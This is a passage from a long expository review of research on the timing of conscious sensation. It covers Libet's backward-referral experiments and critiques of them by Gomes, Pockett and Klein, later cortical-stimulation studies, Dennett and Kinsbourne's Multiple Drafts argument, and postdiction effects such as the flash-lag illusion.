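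A detail that Libet's group mentioned in passing provides some evidence for this. When a train of pulses to the brain needed 200 milliseconds to produce a sensation and the experimenters continued it for 500, patients said the sensation lasted as long as one from a 300-millisecond train to the skin. The first 200 milliseconds therefore added nothing to the length of the sensation. Libet could accept this result too, since he thought the sensation began when the train reached its minimum duration. But it counts against treating the sensation as a late response to the first pulse.

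If the effective part of the stimulus begins only at the end of the required train, that is the moment to compare with the touch. Take a cortical train that needs 500 milliseconds, with a touch 200 milliseconds after it starts, and let *D* be the delay before an effective stimulus of either kind becomes conscious:

touch becomes conscious at 200 + *D*

cortical sensation becomes conscious at 500 + *D*

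The touch comes first by 300 milliseconds whether *D* is 50 or 500 milliseconds. So the result that led Libet to propose backward referral need not involve any reversal of order, and it doesn't establish the value of *D*. On Gomes's reading, Libet's half-second delay is still possible, but it doesn't require backdating.

Gomes applied the same change of starting point to the later order judgements. Libet's group had estimated when a touch would have to come for each patient to feel it together with the brain stimulus. The last column gives Gomes's recalculation of these times. For the lemniscus, it also allows about 25 milliseconds for the weak skin trains to become effective.

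| Patient | Site of brain train | Felt together if touch comes, from start of train | From end of required train |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.W. | Cortex | 220 ms after | 20 ms after |
| C.J. | Cortex | 454 ms after | 154 ms after |
| M.T. | Cortex | 95 ms after | 155 ms before |
| H.S. | Lemniscus | 12 ms before | 262 ms before |
| G.S. | Lemniscus | 20 ms before | 195 ms before |

J.W.'s figure is almost exactly what Gomes predicts. The other two cortical figures do not match his prediction, but neither deserves much confidence. C.J. needed a train of about 300 milliseconds, but the experimenters never gave him a touch more than 200 milliseconds after the train began, so the figure of 454 milliseconds is an extrapolation. M.T. compared the cortical sensation with a faint flash of light instead of a touch, and the flash may take longer to become conscious. A fourth patient, O.K., mostly felt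 the touch first even when it came 500 milliseconds after the train began, although only 400 milliseconds of stimulation were needed to produce a sensation. Libet's group thought that O.K.'s results agreed with the rest, but Gomes could not see how.

Even after the recalculation, Gomes has to explain a difference between the lemniscus and the cortex, just as Libet does. When timing is measured from the start of the train, the lemniscus looks normal and the cortex looks late. Measuring from the end makes the cortex look roughly normal, at least in J.W., but then the lemniscus looks about 230 milliseconds early.

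He offers two explanations. First, every pulse to the lemniscus produces a primary response in the cortex, and these responses might prepare the cortex so well that the sensation follows almost at once when the train is long enough. Second, the difference may lie in the touches. In the lemniscus tests, these were trains of pulses so weak that patients could not feel a single pulse on its own. If faint touches take longer to become conscious, the lemniscus sensation would seem early by comparison.

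### How late is a faint touch?

If there is no backdating, the lemniscus results give a minimum delay for the touch. Patients felt the two stimuli together when the touch came about 230 milliseconds before the lemniscus train had lasted long enough to produce a sensation. The touch must therefore have taken at least 230 milliseconds to become conscious, and longer if the lemniscus sensation was also delayed after its train.

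Gomes gets another lower bound from the masking experiments. Libet's estimate of 225 to 300 milliseconds for most patients includes the 100 milliseconds that the cortical train had to last. But the train may start to disrupt the sensation from its first pulse, even if it must last 100 milliseconds to complete the disruption, and in that case the 100 milliseconds shouldn't be counted. Gomes therefore puts the lower bound between 125 and 300 milliseconds.

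Both estimates apply only to faint touches. The masking estimate assumes that the cortical train prevented the experience, but the train might instead have erased the memory of a touch the patient had briefly felt. The 230-millisecond estimate comes from only two men and assumes that backward referral doesn't occur. If the brain dates both sensations back in time, as Libet thought, we can't infer from the order of the reports how long either sensation took to arise.

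In 1972 Libet's group suggested that a short, strong train might set off further activity in the cortex, so that consciousness would still require about 500 milliseconds in all. But J.W. needed a train of only 200 milliseconds, and he felt it at the same time as a touch that came about 220 milliseconds after the train began. If the cortical sensation had taken 500 milliseconds, he should have felt the touch clearly first. Libet later accepted that a sensation arises at or near the end of the required train, whether that lasts 200 milliseconds or 500. It is then unclear why the weakest currents, which need the longest trains, should be used to estimate the delay for an ordinary touch.

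Gomes also doubted that backdating fits what people experience. If a cortical sensation becomes conscious at 500 milliseconds and a touch at 700, the patient should briefly feel only the cortical sensation, then a touch that seems to have come first. People who see a drawing of a cube flip orientation remember how it looked before, so the patients should have noticed something odd, but none reported it. The objection is fair if each sensation becomes conscious separately, but not if the brain settles their order before either becomes conscious.

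### Libet's defence of the time marker

Libet answered Gomes in 2000, and Gomes replied in *Problems in the Timing of Conscious Experience* (2002), which quotes Libet at length. Libet's best argument was that none of the alternatives explained why the primary evoked potential seemed to matter so much. The single rule that felt time depends on the primary response covers touch, stimulation of the lemniscus and the cortical surface, and the stroke patient whose touches seemed late on the damaged side.

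Gomes needs more assumptions, but none is far-fetched. A damaged pathway could be slow. For the lemniscus, he had already suggested that the primary responses might shorten the delay before a sensation, which would give them an important role without making them a time marker. Libet objected that any delay after the required train should be the same for every stimulus that is just strong enough to feel. That would be a reasonable guess if the cortex responded to all such stimuli in the same way, but Libet's own recordings show that it doesn't.

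He also objected that the trains of weak pulses to the skin in the lemniscus tests reached threshold within 33 milliseconds, which could not account for the much longer delay Gomes proposed. But Gomes meant that a faint touch might take longer to become conscious after reaching threshold, not that it took longer to reach threshold. Neither had measurements to show whether this extra time could be as long as 200 milliseconds.

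Attention provides independent evidence against a strict time marker. When two stimuli arrive together, people tend to feel the attended one first, as Wundt had studied in the nineteenth century. Gomes argues that the primary responses to the two stimuli must be simultaneous, so if the brain used these responses to date experience, attention should make no difference. A defender of Libet could say that attention shifts the dating slightly, but the primary response would then be only one influence on the felt time.

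Libet supported the half-second itself by citing the late parts of the evoked potential, the masking and enhancement experiments, and the long trains of pulses that the thalamus required. He also cited a result from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who asked people who normally reacted in about 250 milliseconds to slow down by the smallest amount they could. Their reaction times jumped to about 650 milliseconds. Libet took this as evidence that they had to become conscious of the stimulus before they could deliberately hold back. Gomes thinks the extra 400 milliseconds could just be the time it takes to stop one response and release another. Jensen's result fits both explanations, and it is surprising that Libet relied on it so heavily in an argument about touch.

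Libet and Gomes also disagreed about the quality of the data. Libet had told his critics that the 1979 paper passed rigorous review at the journal *Brain*, and in 2000 he defended the use of a few well-studied cases. A few cases can be enough when the effect is large and the conditions match, but the conditions differed between the cortical and lemniscus tests.

### Facilitation and the 80-millisecond estimate

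In *On subjective back-referral and how long it takes to become conscious* (2002), Susan Pockett proposed that the preparation Gomes had described works by facilitation, in which a neural response grows because one pulse makes the cells more responsive to the next. On her account, each pulse to the cortex leaves it more excitable, until a pulse crosses the threshold for a conscious sensation. Pockett argued that Libet's own 1964 data demonstrate facilitation, which would also help to explain why slow trains of pulses had to last so much longer.

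Pockett concludes that stimuli become conscious after only 80 milliseconds and that the brain does not backdate them. Facilitation alone doesn't establish that figure. It means that the build-up time shouldn't count toward the delay, but other evidence is needed to determine how long the remaining delay is. A cortical train can mask a faint touch 125 milliseconds or more later, which is hard to reconcile with an 80-millisecond delay unless the train erased a memory of the touch. For a firm touch, the masking results don't settle whether the delay is 80 milliseconds.

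The lemniscus results are again difficult to explain. Pockett suggests that facilitation carried over from one trial to the next, so that the lemniscus needed a much shorter train during the timing tests than Libet realised. In his commentary, *The Interpretation of Libet's Results on the Timing of Conscious Events* (2002), Gomes agrees with her main conclusions but not with this explanation. He doubts that Libet would have missed such a change. He also argues that the cortical tests had a similar design, so the same carry-over should have removed the delay there too.

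Libet's reply to Pockett and others, *The timing of brain events* (2006), maintains that a gradual build-up is incompatible with several lines of evidence. He had already argued against a build-up in 1991, pointing out that currents below liminal intensity failed to produce a sensation, although facilitation might eventually have lifted them over the threshold. He also noted that recordings from the cortex showed no progressive change during a train and no special event when it reached its minimum duration, whereas one would expect some sign of a response that was growing from pulse to pulse.

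These are serious objections to the simplest form of facilitation. They are weaker against a process in which very small pulses add nothing and the growth happens in cells that the electrodes did not record, as Gomes had pointed out in 1998. The guessing experiment is also a problem for Pockett, because patients could detect thalamic trains much too short to feel. The early pulses must therefore have done more than prepare the brain for a later one. Facilitation could still explain why the feeling needed a longer train, but only if detection and feeling have different thresholds.

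### How well could the patients tell the order?

All of these accounts rely on the patients' order judgements, which Stanley Klein reanalysed in 2002. He plotted how often each patient gave each answer at each interval. If someone can judge order well, their answers switch sharply from one stimulus to the other as the interval changes. The patients switched gradually, and they answered "together" over a wide range of intervals. According to Gomes, the shifts Libet had reported were not impressive compared with this uncertainty.

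A blurred judgement can still have a well-defined average, so Klein's analysis does not rule out a shift. But when the answers change so gradually, a slight preference for saying "together" or for naming one stimulus can move the average a long way. The method of calculation also matters. Klein estimated J.W.'s cortical delay at 148 milliseconds, while Libet estimated it at 220. Klein could not properly calculate a delay for C.J., because C.J. never felt the cortical stimulus first at any interval tested.

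Klein's figures still show a difference between the two sites. Measured from the end of the required train, the sensation from the lemniscus is about 235 milliseconds early, close to Gomes's figure of 230. Klein thought backdating would be useful because it would let the brain line up sensations that come from the same event but take different times to process, but he didn't think Libet's data established that it happens.

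### Later patients with electrodes

Surgeons now place sheets of electrodes on the brains of some people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, which has allowed other groups to repeat part of Libet's work. Ray and colleagues stimulated the somatosensory or visual cortex of such patients (*Physiology of perception*, 1999). The current needed to produce a sensation hardly changed for trains of pulses lasting 250 milliseconds or more, but rose sharply for shorter ones. They also confirmed that a stimulus too weak to feel can evoke an early response in the cortex.

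This supports Libet's basic finding that duration matters, but the turning point is half his usual figure. Hiremath, Tyler-Kabara and colleagues (2017), in *Human perception of electrical stimulation on the surface of somatosensory cortex*, found something similar in a man with a paralysed arm. With a current near his threshold and 500 pulses a second, he needed a train of at least 200 milliseconds to detect it three-quarters of the time, and always detected a 500-millisecond train. He also needed a one-second gap to recognise two trains as separate, which shows how poorly defined in time these sensations can be.

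Duration also matters when the skin is stimulated. Meador, Ray and colleagues (2000), in *Train duration effects on perception*, gave people trains of electrical pulses on the hand and found that longer trains lowered the threshold for feeling them over the first several hundred milliseconds. The effect was much larger in the affected hands of people with strokes on the right side of the brain. A local anaesthetic raised the threshold but barely altered the effect of duration, so weaker input from the hand does not explain the stroke patients' results. The brain evidently adds up faint touches over a long period. The results don't settle whether it must do so before *any* touch becomes conscious, since a single stronger pulse is enough to be felt.

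In *Direct stimulation of somatosensory cortex results in slower reaction times* (2019), Caldwell, Cronin and colleagues asked four people with epilepsy to press a button as soon as they felt either a touch or stimulation of the cortex. The researchers expected faster responses to the cortical stimulus, because its signal doesn't have to travel from the hand, but all four people responded to it more slowly than to touch. These are their median reaction times in milliseconds.

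| Person | Touch | 200 ms cortical train | 400 ms train | 800 ms train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 459 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 198 | 254 | 261 | 265 |
| 3 | 222 | 442 | 515 | 528 |
| 4 | 201 | 408 | 423 | 400 |

The length of the train made no significant difference to reaction time, as both Libet and Gomes would predict once a train is long enough to feel. Persons 3 and 4 responded to hardly any 100-millisecond trains, so the shortest train they could feel was probably near 200 milliseconds. Adding 200 milliseconds to their reaction times for touch gives 422 and 401, not far from their times for the 200-millisecond cortical trains. Person 2 received a current much further above threshold, felt most of the 100-millisecond trains, and was only 56 to 79 milliseconds slower than for touch. These results fit Gomes's suggestion that a normal delay follows the minimum required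 train. But the fit is only rough, because nobody measured the minimum durations closely, and a button press doesn't show when someone became conscious of the stimulus.

Caldwell and colleagues suggest that an electrode excites neurons in unnatural combinations, including ones that inhibit their neighbours, and may miss deeper areas that normally receive signals from the skin. If so, the slowness comes from the electrode and not from a general requirement for consciousness. *Multi-channel intra-cortical micro-stimulation yields quick reaction times and evokes natural somatosensations* (Bjånes, Bashford and colleagues, 2022) provides some support. The one participant, a paralysed man, had tiny electrodes inside his somatosensory cortex and responded by moving his eyes. His median reaction time was over 260 milliseconds with one electrode, but 187 with four and 195 with eight, at least as fast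 as for a vibration on the arm. Stimulation through several electrodes also felt much stronger. Libet could reply that the man's eyes moved before he was conscious of the stimulus, so even these times don't disprove a half-second delay.

*Perceived Timing of Cutaneous Vibration and Intracortical Microstimulation of Human Somatosensory Cortex* (Christie, Osborn and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to repeating Libet's order judgements. The participant had a spinal cord injury but could still feel his fingertips. The researchers adjusted a vibration on his hand until it felt as strong as stimulation through electrodes in his cortex. He reacted faster to the vibration than to the cortical stimulation, by 48 milliseconds when both were strong and 90 milliseconds when both were weak. When he had to say which came first, however, the cortical stimulus did not reliably seem late. The interval at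 which he was equally likely to name either one ranged from 57 milliseconds in one direction to 50 in the other, and none of these values differed significantly from zero.

This is weaker evidence against Libet, who expected cortical sensations to seem late, than it first appears. The current was roughly four to nine times the weakest that the man could detect, so the train may have become effective very quickly. His order judgements were also only accurate to within about 133 to 230 milliseconds, which could hide a short delay. When both stimuli came at once, he sometimes felt only the vibration. Christie and colleagues did not vary the length of the train, so they could not test whether the felt delay grows with the required duration, as it should for the cortex on either Libet's account or Gomes's.

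None of these later groups repeated the masking experiments or compared touch with stimulation of the medial lemniscus. A new test would be most useful at the lemniscus, because the two accounts disagree there. If experimenters weakened the current until the lemniscus train had to last 500 milliseconds to be felt, then on Libet's account patients should still feel the train and a touch together when both begin at the same time. If Gomes is right that the lemniscus sensation simply follows its required train more quickly, the touch would have to come about 270 milliseconds after the train began for patients to feel the two together. The test would be hard to run, since Libet's patients tended to stop feeling currents that weak.

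## Whether an experience has an exact moment, the argument of 1992

Libet and Pockett disagree about whether a touch takes 500 milliseconds or 80 to become conscious, but both assume it does so at a particular moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne had rejected that assumption ten years before Pockett's paper, in *Time and the Observer*. They accept that experiences are real and happen in the brain, but argue that within a span of up to several hundred milliseconds, there may be no fact about exactly when something became conscious. If so, no measurement could find that moment.

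Libet's stimulation results came from very few patients, so they started with two illusions whose existence nobody disputed.

### The spot that changes colour and the taps that hop

When a small spot of light flashes on a screen and another flashes nearby a moment later, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots were different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it and published the results in 1976. In the version that Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss, a red spot appears first and a green one 200 milliseconds later. People reported that the red spot moved towards the second position and abruptly turned green about halfway there. They could mark where the colour changed with a pointer.

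But when the spot seemed to be halfway, the green light had not yet come on. People report the change even on the first trial, when they cannot know what colour is coming. The brain must therefore produce the colour change after the green flash, although people report that the change came before it.

It is less certain that the change is abrupt, though a gradual change would be just as puzzling. Chong, Hong and Shim (2014), in *Color Updating on the Apparent Motion Path*, note that people in the 1976 experiment matched the moving spot to the first colour when looking near the first position, and to the second colour when looking near the second. In their own experiment, two blue blobs at opposite corners of a square alternated with two green ones at the other corners. This display can look like vertical or horizontal movement, and people practised seeing it either way. When they saw vertical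 movement, a faint cyan target on the vertical path was harder to detect, as if an illusory blue-green blob were in the way, but a pink target was not. However, the target appeared only after the colours had alternated several times, so people could have anticipated the green. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the second colour is a surprise.

The other illusion is felt on the skin. Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick (1972) placed mechanical tappers at two or three points along a person's arm, up to a foot apart. They might give five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. People felt a series of evenly spaced hops up the arm, as though a small animal were running along it, and the illusion became known as the cutaneous rabbit. Even the second tap seems to land farther up the arm than the wrist, but if the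 experimenters give only the five wrist taps, people feel all five at the wrist.

Where someone feels the second tap must therefore depend on the taps near the elbow. The first of these is the sixth tap in the series, which comes four intervals, or 200 to 800 milliseconds, after the second tap.

### Changing the experience or changing the memory

Dennett and Kinsbourne consider two explanations, which they name after two ways of falsifying history. In a *Stalinesque* revision, the brain alters the content before the person experiences it. The brain holds back the red spot until it has processed the green one, and the person then experiences a moving spot that changes colour. The person reports this experience accurately, just as an honest witness could accurately report what happened at one of Stalin's staged trials.

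In an *Orwellian* revision, the person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, but within a fraction of a second the brain replaces that memory with one of a moving spot. The person sincerely reports movement they never experienced. The name comes from the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, which rewrites old records.

Over longer periods, the difference between misremembering and misperceiving is obvious. If someone tampers with your memory after a party on Sunday, and on Monday you vividly recall a woman in a hat who was not there, you did not experience her on Sunday. But suppose a woman without glasses jogs past, and an older memory of someone else with glasses leads you to report, a minute later, that she was wearing them. You might have seen glasses from the start, or you might have seen her without them for an instant and then forgotten. Most people would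 say that one of these must be true, even if nobody can find out which.

A reaction-time test seems like it should settle the question. People would press a button as soon as they experienced a red spot, which a green spot would sometimes follow. Dennett and Kinsbourne did not run this test, but they expected people to respond equally fast with or without the green spot. If the brain held back the experience of red for at least 200 milliseconds, there would be little time left for the press. That result would therefore seem to show that people were conscious of a stationary red spot, as the Orwellian explanation requires.

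A defender of the Stalinesque explanation can answer that the press began unconsciously, as Libet said of fast reactions. This is possible, but it means people can try to respond to an experience, respond before they have it, and not notice.

A similar dispute concerns metacontrast, a form of visual masking. A disc flashes briefly, followed by a ring that fits closely around the place where the disc was. People say they saw only the ring, but if they have to guess whether there were two stimuli, they do much better than chance.

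| What happens | Stalinesque explanation | Orwellian explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The person reports a spot that moved and changed colour | The report is accurate | The person saw two still spots and misremembers them |
| The person presses the button quickly for red | The press began before the experience | The person saw a still red spot, pressed, and forgot it |
| The person denies seeing the disc but guesses well | The disc registered unconsciously | The person saw the disc and forgot it |

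Libet's guessing experiment, in which patients detected pulses they said they had not felt, belongs in the last row. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to the commentaries published with *Time and the Observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) point out that the patients might have felt the pulses briefly and then forgotten them.

### Why better brain recordings might not help

If researchers could record everything in the brain during the colour illusion, they would know when it registered red, when it registered green, when it added the movement and when the button press began. Both explanations could fit all of these recordings and still differ on whether the brain added the movement before or after the person became conscious of the red spot. To settle that, we would need to know when the person became conscious of it.

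If all the information had to reach one place in the brain to become conscious, the moment it arrived there would be the moment of the experience. Descartes thought the pineal gland was that place. Few scientists now believe there is one, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many still reason as though there were. They call this imagined place the *Cartesian Theater*.

Their example is a calculation by the psychologist Ernst Pöppel. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner for a sound than for a light, because the brain processes sound faster. Sound takes about that long to travel 10 metres, so a flash and a bang 10 metres away should produce equally early presses. But the button press is only one point at which the two signals can be compared, so equal timing there does not show that people become conscious of the flash and the bang together. Inside the brain, the signal from the flash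 might reach one area before the signal from the bang and reach another area after it. Unless one of these areas is special, there is no single order of arrival.

In the reply, Dennett and Kinsbourne ask when the British Empire learned of the treaty that ended the War of 1812. Different officials heard at different times, so the best answer is some time between 24 December 1814 and the middle of January 1815. Choosing one official's date would be arbitrary, because the Empire was nothing more than its people and institutions. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the same is true of a person and the processes in that person's brain.

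Someone could deny that consciousness happens at a special place in the brain and still believe that an experience has an exact moment. Brain activity might become conscious, wherever it is, when it acquires some property, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "property K". If K had a sharp onset, researchers could time it, but they would first need a reason to believe that K was the mark of consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that the only available reasons come from K's connection with what people report, remember and do, and that this evidence fits both explanations.

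Their own candidate for K is that a content is conscious when it is part of the temporarily dominant activity in the cortex. This criterion has no natural threshold. If the activity produced by the disc briefly dominates and then fades, nothing determines whether it lasted long enough to count as conscious.

### Multiple Drafts

Their alternative is the *Multiple Drafts* model, in which different parts of the brain work out the colour, position and movement of a spot at different times. No other part has to observe a result for it to become conscious. The results affect one another, as well as speech, memory and action, while the brain continues to revise them. Asking someone what they saw draws out one version, though not an original one, and asking at a different time might draw out another that is no more original.

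Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to an author who emails drafts to colleagues and revises them in response to their comments. If most of the people who matter read an early draft, and the printed article has hardly any readers, it is somewhat arbitrary which version we count as published.

In the colour illusion, the brain registers a red spot, a green spot and movement, and soon settles on the interpretation that a red spot moved and turned green. It usually does so before any earlier interpretation can affect what the person says. When the interval between the flashes is somewhat longer, people report two still spots and a later sense that the first must have moved. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the difference between these cases is real because people notice it, but they deny any further, hidden difference between Stalinesque and Orwellian versions of the case with the shorter interval.

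Dennett and Kinsbourne also argued that the brain need not create the missing images of the spot on its way across, because it only has to represent that the spot moved. The psychologist Roger Shepard objected that the brain sometimes does pass through intermediate states, and they conceded that they had overstated the point. The cyan result that Chong and colleagues later reported is evidence for such states. It hardly weakens the model, since these states could be part of how the brain represents the movement without being a picture it must then inspect.

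The model relies on the difference between when an experience happens and when the experienced events seem to happen. As with the dated letters, the brain could represent two events in one order while processing them in the other. There is some evidence that the brain uses information about timing separately from judging order. Robert Efron (1973) found that people could tell apart two sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in the order of their two parts, even when the parts were much too close together in time for them to say which had come first.

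### What this means for backward referral

Dennett and Kinsbourne don't object to the modest form of Libet's hypothesis, in which the brain represents a touch as having happened earlier. They suggest that the primary evoked potential might serve as a default reference time, though they don't think Libet showed this. They disagree with his belief that the experience begins at a definite moment, when brain activity reaches neuronal adequacy. This belief makes his account Stalinesque, because it treats everything before that moment as preparation.

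"Time and the Observer" illustrates the problem with an experiment by Churchland. She asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they were conscious of a pulse to the skin, and they took 358 milliseconds on average. She subtracted the time needed to produce the word and concluded that they must have been conscious of the pulse by about 200 milliseconds. Libet replied that they could have started to say the word unconsciously. He preferred to let people report without rushing, within a few seconds.

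But a few seconds is long enough for an Orwellian revision. Libet thought normal short-term memory was reliable enough, but as Dennett and Kinsbourne say, that assumes the point at issue. Churchland may have asked too early and Libet too late, and neither had an independent way of choosing the right time. Libet still thought an experience had a clock time, though he admitted that he knew of no method for finding it.

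Libet's masking experiments, his best evidence that we become aware of a touch late, face the same difficulty. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there may be no fact about whether the cortical train prevented the sensation of a touch or erased the memory of it, and the experiments can't show that the touch was still unconscious when the train began. They would still show that the brain's response to a touch can be changed for over a tenth of a second afterward.

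Some times for an experience can still be ruled out. A touch cannot affect experience before its signal reaches the brain, and by the time someone starts to describe it, the relevant information must have reached the parts of the brain that produce speech. The argument casts doubt on attempts to replace that range with a single figure, whether 80 milliseconds or 500.

### Does it follow that there is no fact?

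Several commentators, including the philosophers William Lycan and Robert Van Gulick, accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the view that a statement is meaningless or has no truth value if nobody could test it. The number of dinosaurs alive on a particular day was presumably odd or even, though no one will ever know which. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the same kind of objection about experience, and Dennett and Kinsbourne quote his view that the difficulty of timing an experience is "a methodological problem, not a metaphysical one."

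The accusation is partly unfair. Besides our inability to find the moment, their argument relies on the claim that consciousness is nothing more than many brain processes, which are spread out in time. On that view, there is no further fact about the exact moment, as with the Empire. They would say that dinosaurs can be counted because each is a separate animal, whereas the start of an experience has no such clear boundary.

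Their opponents dispute this. The philosopher Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, distinguishes people who identify consciousness with a role, such as making information widely available in the brain, from those who identify it with the biological state that performs the role. A particular biological state might have an exact beginning even if a role that many processes share may not. In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block also complains that the word "consciousness" covers several things, and that Dennett's theory is false of some and banal of others. The comparison with the Empire would persuade only someone who already thinks that consciousness consists in what the brain's many processes do.

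Most of the commentators accepted the distinction between the time of an experience and experienced time, but it doesn't settle whether an experience has an exact moment either. A letter with an earlier date on it still arrives on a definite day, so the story about letters to Calcutta supports backdating without giving any reason to doubt exact moments. Those doubts come from the claim that the brain has no single recipient like the commander in Calcutta.

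Some philosophers reject the distinction, at least as a general account of experience. In *Experience and Time*, Ian Phillips argues that the temporal structure of experience cannot systematically differ from that of the things a person seems to perceive. If he is right, when a touch seems to come before another sensation, the person must normally experience the touch first. That would rule out Libet's backdating, in which the apparent order is regularly the reverse of the order of the experiences, and weaken the case for Multiple Drafts. Grush treats this dispute as part of a wider one between philosophers who use the fact that experience unfolds in time to explain how we perceive time and those who do not.

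### Whether a theory could decide

The philosopher Andy Clark thought that science might still discover a property that contents need to become conscious and that puts experiences in an absolute order. This is the most promising reply, because it doesn't require believing in a fact that is forever hidden. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block later described how the search might go. Researchers would first find the brain states behind consciousness in clear cases, where people are completely confident and nobody has reason to doubt them, and then look for the same states in disputed cases. If the disc produced such a state before the ring arrived, that would support the view that people saw the disc and forgot it.

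Dennett and Kinsbourne had already answered a similar proposal from Van Gulick. They said that the evidence for choosing the brain state would again come from people's reports, which fit both explanations. This is a real difficulty, because the brain produces both early and late activity when someone clearly sees a disc, so clear cases alone may not show which is the experience. People who choose the early activity will tend to favour Orwellian explanations, and those who choose the late activity, Stalinesque ones.

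Still, scientists often choose between theories that fit the same observations because one is simpler or explains more. Dennett and Kinsbourne do this themselves. They mention the idea that people are conscious of the image moving across their retinas whenever their eyes move, but forget it each time. No subject's report could refute this, but they call it "insanely radical", and nobody is likely to disagree. If we can reject that Orwellian explanation on general grounds, we might be able to reject others.

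The length of the delay could also matter, because a Stalinesque explanation becomes less attractive as the delay grows, unless there is other evidence that experience is so late. A delay of 200 milliseconds is easier to accept than the 800 or so that the slowest version of the skin illusion would require. Neri, Catrambone and colleagues (2025), in *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion*, report a visual version with half a second between flashes.

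Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim that nobody can find an independent reason to choose one brain state is therefore an unproven prediction about science. Their view also implies that there may be no answer to whether someone was briefly conscious of the disc. They accept this, and reply that consciousness can seem to be all or nothing without being so.

Anyone who believes that an experience has an exact moment must also accept one of two odd consequences. If experience comes early, people can be sincerely wrong about what they experienced a fraction of a second ago. If it comes late, they can press a button to signal an experience they have not yet had. Believers in an exact moment can't say which mistake people are making until someone finds a good reason to identify consciousness with one stage of the brain's activity.

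## Later events that change what was perceived, since 2000

Since 2000, researchers have measured how long after an event a second event can still change what people say they perceived. They call such effects *postdiction*. The colour-changing spot and the taps that hop up the arm are earlier examples, but newer experiments control the timing more finely. Some also disturb or record brain activity while the perception is still forming.

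### The flash that lags behind

When a light flashes exactly alongside a moving object, the flash seems to lag behind. In 2000 David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski, neuroscientists at the Salk Institute in California, tested which part of the object's motion affects this flash-lag illusion. Five people watched a ring travel round a circle once a second. A white disc flashed in or near the ring, and the viewers said whether the disc was above or below the ring's centre. After the flash the ring carried on, stopped or reversed.

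When the ring kept moving after the flash, the disc had to flash about 5 degrees further round the circle to look centred. When the ring stopped, there was no illusion. When it reversed, the disc had to flash about 6 degrees in the other direction. The motion before the flash was identical in all three cases, so the motion after it must have made the difference. The results hardly changed when the ring first appeared with the flash and so had no earlier motion.

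Eagleman and Sejnowski then made the ring reverse at various times after the flash. The ring had to move in one direction for 67 to 80 milliseconds to produce nearly the full illusion, and reversing it after 26 milliseconds cancelled the effect. They concluded that the brain uses about 80 milliseconds of later motion to work out where the ring was when the disc flashed. The earliest part of that motion must count most, because the ring travels 29 degrees in 80 milliseconds and a plain average of its positions would put it 14 degrees ahead, more than twice the error people made.

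In the Salk Institute's *We Live In The Past, Salk Scientists Discover*, Eagleman compares consciousness to a live television show broadcast three seconds late to allow editing. The comparison goes further than the experiment, which shows only that the ring's reported position is not settled until at least 80 milliseconds after the flash. Before then, people might have been aware of the flash, or even of the ring in a different place.

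The 80 milliseconds also excludes the time the brain takes to process what the eye receives. Caplette and Gosselin (2026), in *Time²*, complain that researchers often confuse this processing time with the period over which the eye receives information. They estimate that the brain takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to recognise most objects. If the last of the ring's motion takes that long to process, the ring's perceived position would be settled 180 to 230 milliseconds after the flash, which is still a substantial delay but less than half of Libet's.

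### Prediction as a rival explanation

Romi Nijhawan, who brought the illusion to wide attention in 1994, had instead explained it as prediction. He proposed that because the brain takes time to process what the eye receives, it projects a moving object forward to where it should be by now, but cannot do this for a flash, which comes without warning. The simplest form of this idea fails Eagleman and Sejnowski's test, because it implies that the same path before the flash should produce the same illusion whatever the ring does next.

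Yet there is good evidence that the brain predicts motion. *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position in the early visual response* (2023) reports brain recordings in which parts of the visual system represented a moving object at a position before signals from the eye could have indicated that it was there. *The Flash-Lag Effect as a Motion-Based Predictive Shift* (2017) points out a problem with postdiction. If the flash makes the brain restart its calculation of motion, the moving object should seem to change speed at that moment, but nobody has reported this. The same article accepts that displays in which the motion starts or ends with the flash are hard for every current theory to explain.

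The brain may both predict an object's motion and correct the prediction afterwards. *Dynamic predictive coding* (Jiang and Rao, 2024) describes an experiment by Hinze Hogendoorn and colleagues in which an object appeared to move and then unexpectedly reversed. When people only had to detect a target, at a latency of about 350 milliseconds, the moving object interfered most with targets on its original path, as though the brain had assumed it would continue. When they had to tell two targets apart, at about 620 milliseconds, it interfered most with targets on the reversed path. Jiang and Rao built a neural network that predicts the object's next position and corrects that prediction when it is wrong. The network reproduced both this switch and Eagleman and Sejnowski's results.

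So a fast response can depend on an early estimate that the brain has replaced by the time the person makes a slower response. The flash-lag illusion doesn't show whether the person ever experienced the early estimate, which is the same question that divided Stalinesque from Orwellian explanations of the colour-changing spot.

### Lines that share an offset

Much longer effects come from a display called *sequential metacontrast*, which Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne has studied. A vertical line appears for about 20 milliseconds at the centre of a screen. A pair of lines follows, one on each side, then another pair further out, and so on. People see two streams of lines spreading from the centre but not the central line itself, which the later lines mask.

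Each line has an upper and a lower half. If the experimenters shift the lower half of the central line slightly to the left or right, people see that offset in the whole stream, although all the visible lines are straight. If a later line is offset the same way, the two offsets add up and people judge the direction more accurately. If it is offset the opposite way, the two cancel, and people do no better than chance.

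Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, measured how far apart in time two opposite offsets could be and still fuse. They told ten people about the two offsets and asked for the direction of the first. When the second offset came 290 milliseconds after the first, nobody could report it correctly. At 450 milliseconds, about half could. At 570 milliseconds, the offsets no longer fused even for people who knew nothing about the design. In a control experiment, a cue indicating which offset to report didn't help, whether it came before or after the trial.

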